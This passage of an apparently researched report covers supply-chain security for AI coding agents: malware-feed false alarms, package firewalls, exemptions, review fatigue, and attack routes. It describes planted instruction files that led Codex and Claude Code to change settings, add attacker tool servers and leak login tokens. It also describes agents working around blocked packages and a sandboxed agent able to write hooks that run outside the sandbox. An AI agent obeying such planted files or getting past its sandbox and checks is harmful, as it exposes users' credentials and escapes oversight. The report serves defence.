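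The company's result is also about alarms that a person reviews, and automatic blocking would be much more disruptive. Suppose an agent sets up a project with 80 packages, none of them previously approved. If false alarms were spread randomly at 2.9%, about nine in ten such installs would contain at least one. At 0.1%, about one in 13 would. The real figures would be lower, because false alarms tend to recur on the same packages and staff approve many versions in advance. But a setting that suits a reviewer with a short daily list can still make installs fail often.

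### Test demos and pranks

In *MALGUARD*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI between 21 December 2024 and 28 January 2025. It flagged 144. Two of the researchers separately reviewed each flagged package and sent suspicious ones to an outside security expert. They confirmed 113 as malicious, and the other 31 were false alarms. The number of false alarms matters less if nobody needs the packages.

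Twenty-five of the 31 were test demos that users had uploaded. These called functions that malware also uses, such as ones that fetch web pages or start programs, but did nothing harmful with them. The other six were pranks, such as `crazy-thursday`, which started processes on the user's computer to display "Crazy Thursday" messages.

About a fifth of the alarms were false, although the detector flagged only one in 2,000 harmless packages. In the laboratory, where about half the packages were malicious, 99.6% of its alarms were correct. Gao and colleagues reviewed only the flagged packages, so nobody knows how many malicious ones the detector missed.

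Blocking these 31 packages would have caused developers almost no trouble, because an agent has little reason to install somebody's demo. The company had fewer false alarms per day than a registry would, but its 46 were more disruptive because each involved a package its products used.

### Why old malware lists contain so many mistakes

Three experts working with Guo and colleagues re-examined 7,787 npm versions that earlier sources had listed as malicious, and rejected 1,367 of them (17.6%, or about one in six). This figure doesn't measure the error rate of a live firewall feed.

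The data came from five research collections from 2020 to 2024, plus packages named in OSV's and Snyk's advisories whose code the researchers had recovered from mirror servers. Some of the labels were outdated. Maintainers of a live feed can withdraw a mistaken report, but the report usually stays in a research collection unless somebody cleans the data.

The experts also used a strict test, keeping a package only if at least two of them agreed that it performed a recognisable malicious action. They looked mainly at lines that two scanners had marked, so they might have rejected a version like axios 1.14.1, which contained no malware itself but installed a package that did. A firewall would be right to block that version. Spam packages could fail the test too, and blocking those rarely hurts anyone.

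The figure also doesn't account for how many people wanted to install the rejected packages. It counts a mistaken listing of a popular package, which can block thousands of installs, the same as one of an obscure package that may never block any.

### When a feed lists a popular package

On 26 May 2026 OSV withdrew 157 malware reports about npm and PyPI packages. All the reports came from Amazon Inspector, the AWS program that scans new releases. Gooding's *OSV Withdraws 157 Malware Reports After Automated False Positives* lists FastAPI, a widely used Python web framework, among the affected packages. According to daily.dev, they also included many AI tools and MCP servers, which connect models to outside programs.

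OSV's *MAL-2026-4750* (2026) records the reasoning behind the FastAPI verdict. Version 0.136.3 added a package called fastar to the optional dependencies that FastAPI's recommended install command includes. Amazon objected that the README didn't mention fastar and that the name resembled FastAPI's. It called this a way to attack users "regardless of what 'fastar' currently contains", but didn't identify any malicious code in either package. An unexpected new dependency is a good reason to investigate, because the axios attackers used one, but it isn't enough for a malware verdict.

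According to the hosts of a podcast by OpenSourceMalware, which collects reports of malicious packages, AWS's explanation is that new detection rules flagged packages too readily. The hosts could not tell what AWS or OSV had checked by hand. AWS describes its method as automated detection combined with expert review, but daily.dev, summarising a post by Socket, says that a pipeline added in October 2025 passed the reports to OSV without human validation.

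Some of the 157 packages whose reports were withdrawn really were malware, and AWS began to restore those reports. Paul McCarty, one of the podcast's hosts, estimated that he had found between eight and fifty such cases. Over a few days, a tool that copied OSV exactly would have blocked harmless packages and then allowed some malicious ones.

The error rate depends on the total used for comparison. The 157 mistaken reports are less than 0.1% of the roughly 188,550 malicious packages that AWS had identified by mid-May, but most of those packages came from one spam campaign. The 157 reports equal about a quarter of the 619 packages that AWS identified in April. The April comparison is more relevant to someone deciding whether to trust new entries, although the mistakes came from new rules and not from an ordinary month's work.

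Similar mistakes have happened elsewhere:

| Package | Cause of the wrong verdict | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| `inventory` (npm), June 2024 | Faulty import into the public feed | About three days |
| `stylus` (npm), July 2025 | An associated maintainer account had published a different, malicious package | About 12 hours |
| `@ctrl/tinycolor` 4.2.0 (npm), September 2025 | Probably a record that did not yet reflect the clean new release | Still flagged in a test on 18 September |
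| Many packages in Socket's service, January 2026 | Not stated | 2 hours 41 minutes |
| FastAPI 0.136.3 (PyPI), May 2026 | New detection rules | About seven hours in the public feed |

The `inventory` dates come from OSV's *MAL-2024-2531* (2024), and the tinycolor test comes from Classmethod's *I tested extended scanning of container images containing tinycolor*. In the tinycolor case, the harmless release that followed an attack still counted as malicious, so a developer who upgraded to escape the malware would have received another warning.

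Commercial feeds also flag harmless packages by mistake. Pingoru's *Packages are being incorrectly flagged as malware* (2026) reproduces Socket's notice about the January incident, which affected the service that other programs query. Socket's firewall and products that use Socket's data, such as Replit's, may therefore have blocked harmless packages that evening.

The stylus case did the most documented damage. Stylus is a tool for writing web page styles. Checkmarx's *When Vigilance Causes an Outage* explains that npm banned the account and marked all its packages as malware, then replaced stylus with an empty placeholder. Builds failed wherever a project downloaded stylus from npm, including projects that used it only indirectly. In a forum thread titled *Stylus*, users of the web framework Frappe found that they could no longer build it because one of its components needed the package.

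Most of the evidence on FastAPI is of emergency reviews and of maintainers having to prove that their packages were safe. But a listing can stop a build. For example, Douglas recommends an automated GitHub check that fails whenever a proposed change introduces a listed package.

### What a wrong block costs when an agent is installing

A person who sees that FastAPI is blocked will probably suspect a mistake and look for news, while an agent may try to finish the task some other way.

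The easiest way around a block on a harmless package is to use another version. OSV listed only one FastAPI release, so an agent could have installed the previous one, and a mirror that hides blocked versions would have switched to it without an error. This wouldn't have worked for stylus, because npm had removed every version.

The agent might then substitute a different package, which may be unfamiliar or even malicious, so a mistaken block can introduce the risk that blocking is meant to prevent. Checkmarx warned that the stylus outage gave attackers an opportunity to suggest suspicious workarounds, although it had no confirmed cases. A user in the Frappe thread asked for a workaround, and an agent searching the web for a solution could read and follow an attacker's reply in such a thread.

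The agent might also write the missing function itself, as the agents in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* did when they couldn't get a package. This may be fine for a few lines of text formatting, but it is much worse for a web framework, where the developer gets a large amount of untested code.

Stopping is the safest response, but the work then waits until a person notices. If the agent runs overnight, one false alarm can waste the whole night.

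If a harmless package is flagged as malicious after it has been installed, a developer who follows GitHub's standard malware advice may also spend hours replacing keys that nobody has stolen.

The agent should not overrule the block, even when the stated reason is as weak as FastAPI's, because a malicious package can contain false claims that it is safe. It should report the package, version and feed record to a person, and continue with work that doesn't need the package.

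### Appeals

The lasting remedy for a wrongly blocked package is to correct the feed. OpenSSF asks anyone who finds a mistake in its *malicious packages* feed to open a GitHub issue with the package name, the wrongly listed versions and any useful links. Maintainers then withdraw the whole report or mark the harmless versions within it.

Correcting the mistake can be quick, as it was for FastAPI, but a developer with a blocked build cannot control the timing. The stylus maintainers drew attention to their problem on social media, then worked with GitHub and npm to get their package restored. A less popular project might not have managed this.

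Companies with their own copies of npm packages recovered faster from the stylus outage. Their security staff inspected the package, concluded that it was harmless and restored the cached version. But Checkmarx points out that such a company may also be slower than npm to block a package that really is malicious.

### How exemptions weaken a firewall

Until a feed is corrected, a company can exempt the package so that the firewall allows it. Each exemption also gives attackers a possible way in. At 1.24 false alarms a day, the company in Montaruli and colleagues' study would have to clear about 450 a year. If staff exempted a whole package each time, most of the company's 584 packages could be exempt within a year, although repeated alarms about the same packages would reduce the number. The firewall would then no longer check much of the code the company uses.

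Exempting only the exact version avoids most of this. Exempting the exact file by its checksum is safer still, because a different file under the same version number won't pass. OSV's record for FastAPI includes the checksums of both files in the release.

An exemption should apply only to the verdict that somebody has reviewed. If a developer concludes that one record is wrong, the firewall can ignore that record and still block the package if another source reports it. The cooldown should also stay in force, because a mistake in a malware feed is no reason to accept an hour-old release.

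Exemptions also need an expiry date. Someone who exempted all 157 packages after OSV's withdrawal would have let through the ones that turned out to be malware, and a permanent exemption would have kept allowing them after AWS restored the reports. If the exemption expired after a few days, the firewall would check the corrected feed again. Most mistaken listings would be gone by then, and a person would need to recheck only the rest.

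## What does an install-time check miss?

Even a firewall that never blocked a harmless package would let some harm through. The package may not have been assessed yet, or it may be unwanted software that isn't malware. The code may arrive by a route that the tool doesn't watch, or from a registry that its feed doesn't cover. The agent may also pick a legitimate package that is a poor choice. Each gap needs a different control, and none of these controls closes its gap completely.

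### Packages that nobody has judged yet

In October 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of the npm package for Tensorlake, a cloud service that runs agents and their code in isolation. Researchers detected it about 11 minutes later, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). The package has about 12,000 downloads a week, so at an even rate about 13 people or build servers would have downloaded the malware in that time. At the rate of the malicious LiteLLM downloads in March, there would have been more than 8,000.

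A cooldown protects people who can wait, but those who install a package within minutes of its release need a defence that limits what the malware can do. The Tensorlake malware started from an install script, so a package manager with these scripts disabled would not have run it. Disabling install scripts does not stop malware in the library's own code, which runs on import.

A sandbox limits the damage in both cases. It is usually a container or virtual machine in which the harness runs the agent's commands. Malware can read the files inside the sandbox and use the network connections the sandbox allows, but it can't reach the developer's SSH keys, browser logins or other projects. If the sandbox holds only the project's code, malware like LiteLLM's has little to steal.

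The protection doesn't extend outside the sandbox. Developers install Tensorlake's package on their own machines and build servers to use the service, so the malware ran outside the isolation that Tensorlake sells. A developer who copies a finished project out of a sandbox and runs it also brings any import-time malware with it.

Network rules have a similar limit because most projects need GitHub. The Miasma worm, which attackers used against Red Hat's npm packages in June, uploaded stolen keys to public GitHub repositories. A sandbox that allowed connections to GitHub could have let the worm upload them. Tighter rules also have a drawback, as Davidovich and colleagues found that agents solved fewer tasks under company-style restrictions.

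An agent often needs some keys inside the sandbox, for example to test a connection to a database or a model. These keys should have as few permissions as possible and expire soon. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports how the security company Wiz traced two stolen keys for AI models. The thieves took them from hosting platforms, not through packages, but the timing is still relevant to how soon keys should expire. In both cases they made a single test call within 30 minutes. Heavy use came days later, with about 800,000 calls in 30 hours starting on the fourth day in one case and about 1.7 million in 13 hours on the seventh day in the other.

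Keys that expired after a day would have prevented the heavy use in both cases, though not the test calls. But a thief who knew a key would expire could start sooner. The second key had restrictions, and over a million of the calls still succeeded, so a restriction helps only if it blocks what the thief wants to do.

Revoking a stolen key can also be dangerous. Under some circumstances, the Tensorlake malware could wipe the user's home directory if a stolen GitHub token was revoked. A victim should therefore shut down the infected machine first, then revoke the token from another one.

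### Software that is unwanted but not malware

Cline is a coding agent with a command-line version on npm. On 17 February 2026 somebody used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0. Cline's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) reports that the program itself was identical to the previous release and only the manifest had changed. The manifest had a new version number and an install script that installed the latest release of OpenClaw, a popular third-party agent that runs on the user's own machine.

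The release had about 4,000 downloads in eight hours, according to StepSecurity's count, reported in The Hacker News. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) rates the impact as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate project and the script didn't start OpenClaw's background service. It describes the attack as having "more the character of a prank". Plate works for Endor Labs, which sells a malware feed.

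A feed has to turn such a release into a yes or a no, and the sources disagreed:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 February, 11:26 UTC | Somebody publishes version 2.3.0 |
| 17 February, 19:30 UTC | Cline deprecates it, seven minutes after publishing the clean version 2.4.0 |
| 18 February | Endor Labs reports that its feed detected the release as malware |
| 19 February, 15:17 UTC | GitHub publishes an advisory with severity "low" |
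| 12 March | Earliest import listed in OSV's malware record |
| 7 September | GitHub's own malware report joins that record |

GitHub's advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) reproduces, came two days after the release and didn't classify the release as malware. A firewall that blocks only "MAL-" records would have ignored the advisory. Datadog's wrapper would probably have shown only a warning.

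The malware record, OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), is titled "Malicious code in cline" but includes GitHub's statement that OpenClaw is not malicious. It has the same publication time as the advisory, although its list has no imports from before 12 March, 23 days after the release. Snyk also lists the version as a malicious package, while Rizwan writes that Cline delivered no malicious code to anyone.

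Blocking the release was still right. Nobody at Cline had authorised it, and a thief who could add this install script could have added a worse one. The script also fetched whatever OpenClaw release was newest when it ran, so its effect could have changed without any change to Cline's package. If a feed lists only code judged harmful, it will miss such a release, or the people who run it will argue about the release for weeks. It is better to check whether the real maintainers published the release, which they can answer within hours.

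Endor Labs' detector compared the release with the previous version and found a new install script, missing provenance and a different publishing account. Finding these changes didn't require judging OpenClaw. But pnpm's rule on publisher evidence might have missed the release, because the Cline version with provenance that Plate shows for contrast was a nightly test build, and pnpm doesn't compare stable versions with prereleases.

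Cline's install script ran a second npm command that installed OpenClaw. A wrapper that had already checked its list would not have detected that command, and checking transitive dependencies wouldn't have helped, because OpenClaw wasn't one. A proxy might have detected the download, but OpenClaw was a legitimate package.

Disabling install scripts fits this case best. Nothing else in the package had changed, so the release would have done no harm if the setting also covered tools that users install for the whole machine, as they do with Cline. The setting would not have stopped an attacker who changed the Cline program itself.

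A cooldown works less well when a bad release stays on the registry. Deprecation only adds a warning, and Plate could still download version 2.3.0 on 18 February. Under a one-day cooldown, 2.3.0 became old enough to install eight hours before its clean replacement did. In that window, a package manager would have chosen 2.3.0 unless it skipped deprecated versions. A longer cooldown would only delay this window, not shorten it.

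The theft shows how a credential control can fail. The researcher Adnan Khan had reported on 1 January that outsiders could reach Cline's publishing credentials through an automated workflow in which Claude sorted incoming GitHub issues. Cline acted only when Khan made the report public on 9 February. It then deleted the wrong npm token, and npm's management page showed no active tokens, so the team thought it had finished. The stolen token still worked eight days later. Cline now publishes without long-lived tokens and checks that old credentials have stopped working.

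### Editor extensions

Editor extensions are add-ons that run inside a code editor with its permissions. Anthropic publishes one that connects Claude Code to Microsoft's VS Code and to editors built on the same code, such as Cursor. On 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace served backdoored copies of this extension for about 11 hours. At most 5,000 users received one, according to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*.

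The copies sent details of the machine to the attacker, authorized the attacker's key to log in, and tried to open a lasting connection to the machine. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the connection failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights. Uninstalling the extension may not be enough, since it left background scripts behind.

The malicious code in a poisoned Claude Code extension ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, before the user did anything with it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that Cursor updates extensions automatically by default. With that setting on, neither the developer nor an agent had to issue an install command, so a hook had nothing to check. The download would not have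 passed through a firewall in front of npm and pip either.

A scanner watching the public marketplaces would also have found nothing. Early reports placed the malware on Open VSX, the open marketplace from which Cursor gets its extensions. Cursor later found that the attacker had used a stolen credential to put the copies directly into Cursor's cache, and that they were never on Open VSX. Cursor's account is more credible than the early reports because it blames Cursor's own systems. Microsoft found no malicious copy on its marketplace or on npm, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026).

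A company mirror for packages has the same weakness, because it also sits between the source and the user. The remedy is to compare each file's checksum with the original publisher's, because checking the name and version isn't enough. A cooldown might not have helped here. The attacker wrote to the cache without publishing anything at the source, so a tool that looked up the release date there could have found the date of a clean file.

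Attackers can exploit the names of extensions too. Cursor, Windsurf and two similar editors inherited Microsoft's list of recommended extensions, but some of these did not exist on Open VSX, so anybody could have claimed their names. The security company Koi found this, according to Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks*. In the forum thread *Flawed extension scanning*, a Cursor user reports that Cursor carried over their VS Code extensions by name, and that one of those names belonged to a malicious extension on Open VSX. This is a single user's report, but malware can get in by a similar route through hallucinated package names.

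A company can control editor extensions by keeping a list of approved ones with fixed versions and checksums, and switching off automatic updates. This delays fixes, and it fails if somebody records the checksum of a copy that has already been tampered with. Running the whole editor in a sandbox would limit the damage from a malicious extension, but developers usually sandbox only the agent's commands.

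Credential limits also matter because an agent's logs can leak. Cursor's investigation traces the attack to agent session logs that Cursor had shared with Fireworks AI, a company that trains and runs models. An access key for the logs leaked from Fireworks, and a few logs contained working credentials that led the attacker to Cursor's internal tools. A key that an agent reads may remain in its logs long after the task, so it is safer to let the agent use keys without seeing them.

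### Configuration files that run code

Editors, agents and package managers read configuration files from the project folder. Several kinds of these files can contain commands, so a developer or an agent may start an attacker's program without installing anything.

The Miasma worm used this route. In one example from SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*, a commit to a JavaScript project looked like a routine dependency update but added six files. Five of them existed only to start the sixth, which stole keys for cloud services, GitHub and npm. Across the campaign, SafeDep found launchers for seven tools: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, VS Code, npm, and the package managers Composer (PHP) and Bundler (Ruby). The worm affected 121 repositories.

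Some launchers run when a developer installs dependencies or runs tests. Others run when the editor opens the folder or an agent session begins, usually after a one-time prompt asking whether the user trusts the folder. SafeDep says developers click through this prompt without reading it, which is plausible, but SafeDep sells security tools and gives no figures. npm 12 blocks dependencies' scripts by default, but this would presumably not stop the npm launcher, which is one of the project's own scripts.

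Hooks can check an install, but they can also run an attacker's commands. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) found that hooks and other settings in an untrusted project could run commands in Claude Code and steal the user's Anthropic key. Rapid7 describes a related flaw in Cursor, which before version 3.0.0 ran hook commands from a project's files without asking. An agent confined to a sandbox could create such a file itself, and so might have got a command to run outside the sandbox.

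Developers should therefore open unfamiliar projects in a sandbox and store the editor's settings outside it. If the harness can be limited to hooks that an administrator has approved, the company should turn that setting on. Neither step protects a developer who trusts a familiar project after an attacker has changed it, as in the Miasma commit. To catch such a change, someone has to review configuration files as carefully as code.

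### Instruction files, tool servers and build workflows

Agents also follow instructions in project files. The security company Forever Security found an instruction file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer, where Codex would read it as guidance. The file contained instructions to change Codex's machine-wide settings, add a tool server (a program that gives the agent extra abilities) and install the npm package `function-color`. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* reports that Forever's own product blocked the package.

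The package was the last of the file's three steps. If Codex had followed them in order, it would have changed its settings and added the attacker's server before a firewall had a package to check. In Forever's isolated tests, Codex ran the program that the file named in over 90% of attempts. Forever also wrote a similar file for Claude Code. In about half of those tests, Claude Code sent its connection through the researchers' server, which exposed the user's login token.

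A list of approved tool servers, kept in settings that the agent can't change, blocks most of this route, but an approved server can still become malicious after an update. Agent skills need the same care because they may include their own scripts. The firewall can check a package that a skill tells the agent to install, but not a script that came with the skill.

A package firewall would not normally inspect a build workflow that runs an attacker's commands directly. Between 10 and 12 November 2026, attackers with 4,833 stolen GitHub accounts put malicious code into 8,093 repositories, according to Aikido's count in *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026). They altered an existing build workflow in 7,309 of those repositories, about 90%, and added a malicious install script to only 771.

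The attackers often removed their changes within minutes, and in one project after about 50 seconds, so a scan of the repository's current files might find nothing. The code also tried to make its temporary access permanent by creating new keys in AWS and, in Azure, adding logins that would keep working after the owners had replaced their secrets. Short-lived credentials would not prevent this unless the build also lacked permission to create new credentials. Requiring a second person to approve workflow changes would block an attacker with one stolen account, unless that account can override the rule.

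Some downloads involve neither a registry nor a project. Trend Micro reports that attackers set up GitHub repositories offering malware disguised as Claude Code's source code within 24 hours of Anthropic accidentally publishing the real code in March 2026. An agent that fetches and runs a script from such a page bypasses the package manager. A network rule can limit agents to approved servers, but GitHub is usually one of them, so a sandbox is the better protection.

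### Registries that the feed does not cover

The November campaign also reached Packagist, the registry for PHP packages, and two Go modules. Of the three firewalls compared earlier, Semgrep's and Replit's cover Go, but none lists Packagist. With any of them in place, an agent could have installed the malicious PHP release without a check, and the log would have shown nothing unusual.

A feed can also have thin coverage of a registry that its seller lists, as AWS's feed does for PyPI, so a buyer should ask how many recent verdicts the feed has for each registry the company's agents use.

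For registries that the install-time check doesn't cover, a team can use an approved-source list, enforced by the same kind of network rule that keeps agents away from untrusted servers. If the team needs packages from one of those registries, it can examine them and copy them into a private registry. An approved-source list doesn't screen individual packages, so it won't stop malware on npm when npm is an approved source. Deleting malicious code at its origin may not help either, because Go's public download server still had a cached copy of a malicious commit to a Go module.

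### Poor choices that are not malicious

A malware feed does not list legitimate packages that the agent should not have chosen. Vulnerable versions are the easiest of these to block, because databases list them once someone has reported the flaw, and a firewall or hook can then refuse them. Before the flaw is reported, only a sandbox or narrow permissions limit what an attacker can do by exploiting it.

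Abandoned packages are harder to recognise. A package without a release for three years may have lost its maintainer, or it may be finished and still work well. semver's 6.x line has had no release since 2023, and a rule that refused old packages would break many JavaScript tools. Age can justify a warning but not an automatic refusal. An abandoned package may have no known flaw today, but if somebody finds one later, nobody will fix it.

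No database can list needless packages, because whether a package is needed depends on the project. An agent may add a library for a task that ten lines of code or an existing dependency would handle. Each added library brings its own dependencies and more maintainers whose accounts an attacker could steal. A company can require approval for every new package, which also lets it reject abandoned ones. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* recommends that teams make a similar decision about developer tools by establishing why they need a tool, where it comes from, what access it requires and who will maintain it. Approval slows agents down, and a person who approves dozens of packages a day will probably not examine each one.

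### Attack routes and controls

"Limits damage" means that the code still runs but can reach less.

| Route | Package firewall | Install scripts disabled | Sandbox | Narrow, short-lived credentials | Approved-source list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious release without a verdict | Only with a cooldown | Stops install-time code only | Limits damage | Limits damage | No |
| Unauthorised release that adds legitimate software | Only if the feed lists it | Yes, if a script adds it | Limits damage | Little effect on users; protects the publisher | No |
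| Tampered editor extension | Not if it watches only package managers | No | Only if the editor runs inside | Limits damage | Only with checksums |
| Configuration file that runs code | No | No, for most launchers | Only if the editor and agent run inside | Limits damage | No |
| Instruction file that adds a tool server | Checks only packages it requests | No | Limits damage | Limits damage | Yes, if it covers tool servers and the agent can't edit it |
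| Altered build workflow | No | No | Little effect if the build's secrets are inside | Limits damage, if the build can't create new credentials | No |
| Script downloaded from a website | No | No | Limits damage | Limits damage | Only if the website is not on the list |
| Package from an uncovered registry | No | Depends on the package manager | Limits damage | Limits damage | Yes |
| Version with a known vulnerability | Only if it checks vulnerabilities | No | Limits damage | Limits damage | Only if it names versions |
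| Abandoned or needless package | No | No | Limits damage if the package later turns harmful | Limits damage if the package later turns harmful | Only if someone approves each package |

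## How does blocking compare with human review?

A person has to fill some of the gaps in install-time checks, for example by deciding whether a project needs a package at all. People can also look for malware at two points when an agent writes the software. A developer can approve or refuse the install command before it runs, and a colleague can review the pull request after the agent has finished.

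### What a reviewer checks, and when

A thorough reviewer of a new dependency would ask whether the project needs the package, whether its name and source are right, who maintains it and what its licence requires. The reviewer would then read the code in the published package and do the same for its transitive dependencies. They would also need to review each update, because a trusted package can change.

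Few people review dependencies thoroughly every time. *Trusting code in the wild* (2024), a survey of Rust developers, asked how they would treat changes to a dependency from particular contributors. They could refuse the code, read every line, skim it, or accept it without review. Developers may call either reading every line or skimming a review, so a company that requires "review" should define what it means.

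An agent that adds a package usually works in this order:

1. The agent proposes an install command, which the developer may have to approve.
2. The package manager installs the package and its dependencies.
3. The agent writes code that uses the package and runs the tests.
4. The agent opens a pull request, and a build server installs everything again to test it.
5. A colleague reviews the pull request.

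By the fifth step, malware that runs on install or import has probably run on the developer's machine and on the build server. Bagmar and Saraf point out that automated builds can run changed dependencies before anyone sees the change. A reviewer who rejects the pull request still keeps the malware out of the finished application, but can't undo the theft of a key.

Pull-request review is a reasonable time to judge everything about a dependency except whether it is malware. An unnecessary package or an unsuitable licence does no harm between installation and review, and a vulnerable version seldom does.

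### Approving commands out of habit

Developer approval of an install command comes early enough to stop malware, but it works only if developers read what they approve. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

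Install requests may get more attention than most others. About three quarters of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and some interviewees said they hesitated to allow package installation. The survey has no separate figure for installs.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most of what an agent asks to do is harmless and a careful person would approve it too. A more useful measure is how often people approve something they should have refused.

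*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the agent was supposed to do. Participants who decided on each action separately approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (40.3%). Another group first wrote standing rules and decided only on the actions that the rules referred to them. This group approved 133 of 199 overreaching actions (66.8%), although these may have been the less obvious cases.

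The experiment shows that people often approve actions they should reject, even when they have to decide on every one. It did not test package installs, so 40% is not an estimate of how many malicious installs developers would approve.

Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

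Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness probably doesn't cause carelessness, but these figures give little reason to expect warnings or training courses to help much.

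These figures are self-reported, and some of the approvals were no doubt reasonable because the action was familiar or the agent was working in a sandbox. Developers may also remember being more careful than they were, so the true figures could be worse.

Even an attentive developer can lack the information to decide whether to approve a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user approval played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 of these, the prompt displayed a command but not its effects. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it means approving all the code in that script.

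When a developer approves `npm install` for one package, npm may also install dozens of others that the prompt didn't list. A harness could display the full list, with the age and publisher of each package. Wu and colleagues suggest previews of this kind, and they found that developers who inspect code changes were less likely to approve several risky actions without a close look. Nobody has tested whether a preview would lead to better decisions about packages.

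Harnesses could also request approval less often. If reading files and running tests needed no approval, a request to install a new package would be unusual enough to notice.

### Judging a package by its reputation

People who stop to consider a package rarely read its code. Bagmar and Saraf cite earlier studies in which developers judged dependencies by reputation. Some developers don't even check reputation. *What are the characteristics of highly-selected packages?* (2022) describes a survey by Haenni and colleagues, who found that developers generally used any package that did the job.

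A package's reputation is a sensible shortcut for both people and tools, but it fails against hijacked releases and depends on the developer having the right package in mind.

People sometimes request the wrong package, as they do with sklearn. Python developers use that name in their code for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, but on PyPI it belongs to a deprecated placeholder that tells people to install scikit-learn instead. Bagmar and Saraf still counted nearly 1.8 million downloads of the placeholder in one month in mid-2026. Automated builds account for many of these, but people presumably wrote most of the files that tell those builds what to install. The placeholder is harmless, but its owner could have made it malicious.

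None of this evidence measures how often people catch malicious packages. Bagmar and Saraf say they ran no human baseline. Tschacher counted misspelled installs, but nobody counted the correct ones, so the count shows that people make such mistakes but not how often.

The human reviewers in studies of malware detectors are experts whose only task is to judge packages, whereas a developer would be judging them while trying to finish a feature.

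No known controlled study has given ordinary developers the same install decisions as agents, so it is unclear whether agents are better or worse than people at spotting a bad package. The case for automatic blocking doesn't depend on the answer, because a malware list catches a known malicious version whether or not a person would have spotted it.

### A clean repository and a malicious package

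Some developers read the code, but they often read the source repository on GitHub because it is easier to browse than the files on npm. npm does not require the two to match, so the code they read may differ from the code they install.

The package codexui-android offered a web interface for OpenAI's Codex and had more than 29,000 weekly downloads. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over 29,000 downloads*, it worked as advertised. About a month after the package first appeared, an update on npm added code that sent the user's Codex login tokens to the attacker's server. This malicious code never appeared in the package's GitHub repository.

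One of these was a refresh token, which a program uses to get new access without asking for a password. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido, who found the attack, says the token doesn't expire, so whoever holds it can keep using the victim's account.

A developer who read every line on GitHub would have approved this package. So would one who read the npm files during the first month, when that decision would have been correct. Reviewing a package therefore means reading the files in the exact version that npm will install. npm can download a package's archive without installing it, and the quickest way to examine an update is to compare its archive with the previous one.

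Blocking had limits here too, because no malware list could include the release until somebody noticed the change. TechRadar doesn't report how long that took, so it is unclear whether a cooldown would have helped. The package's popularity would have made it look safe both to a human reviewer and in a reputation check.

The same account also published an Android app, downloaded more than 50,000 times, that ran the npm package in a sandbox. The app still sent users' Codex credentials to the attacker, because a sandbox can't protect a login that users have to give the tool for it to work.

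### More code than reviewers can read

Agents have increased the amount of code that needs review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI, and the company reached it after ten months.

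Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore handled about twice as many on average.

| | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
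| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests that people approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment is not always careless, because the change may be fine. But reviewers who had twice as much to read and wrote no more about it probably didn't examine each new dependency more closely than before.

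The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that this measure misses many defects. It would also miss most malicious packages, since nobody has a reason to undo a change that added a package that quietly copies keys until someone reports the package.

This was one unusually enthusiastic company, but other data show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged open-source pull requests that a person wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Across 224 organisations that work on AI, AI-assisted pull requests typically had a review rate 8.1 percentage points below that of other pull requests, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). That gap disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor, so a few very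 active people may account for it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents.

Dependencies make the problem worse, because a single line in a manifest can bring in a great deal of code. Farias (2023), in *Introducing "safe npm", a Socket npm Wrapper*, gives the average npm package 79 transitive dependencies, so that one install brings in 80 packages. The time to review them depends on what the reviewer does:

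| Kind of review | Assumed time per package | Time for 80 packages |
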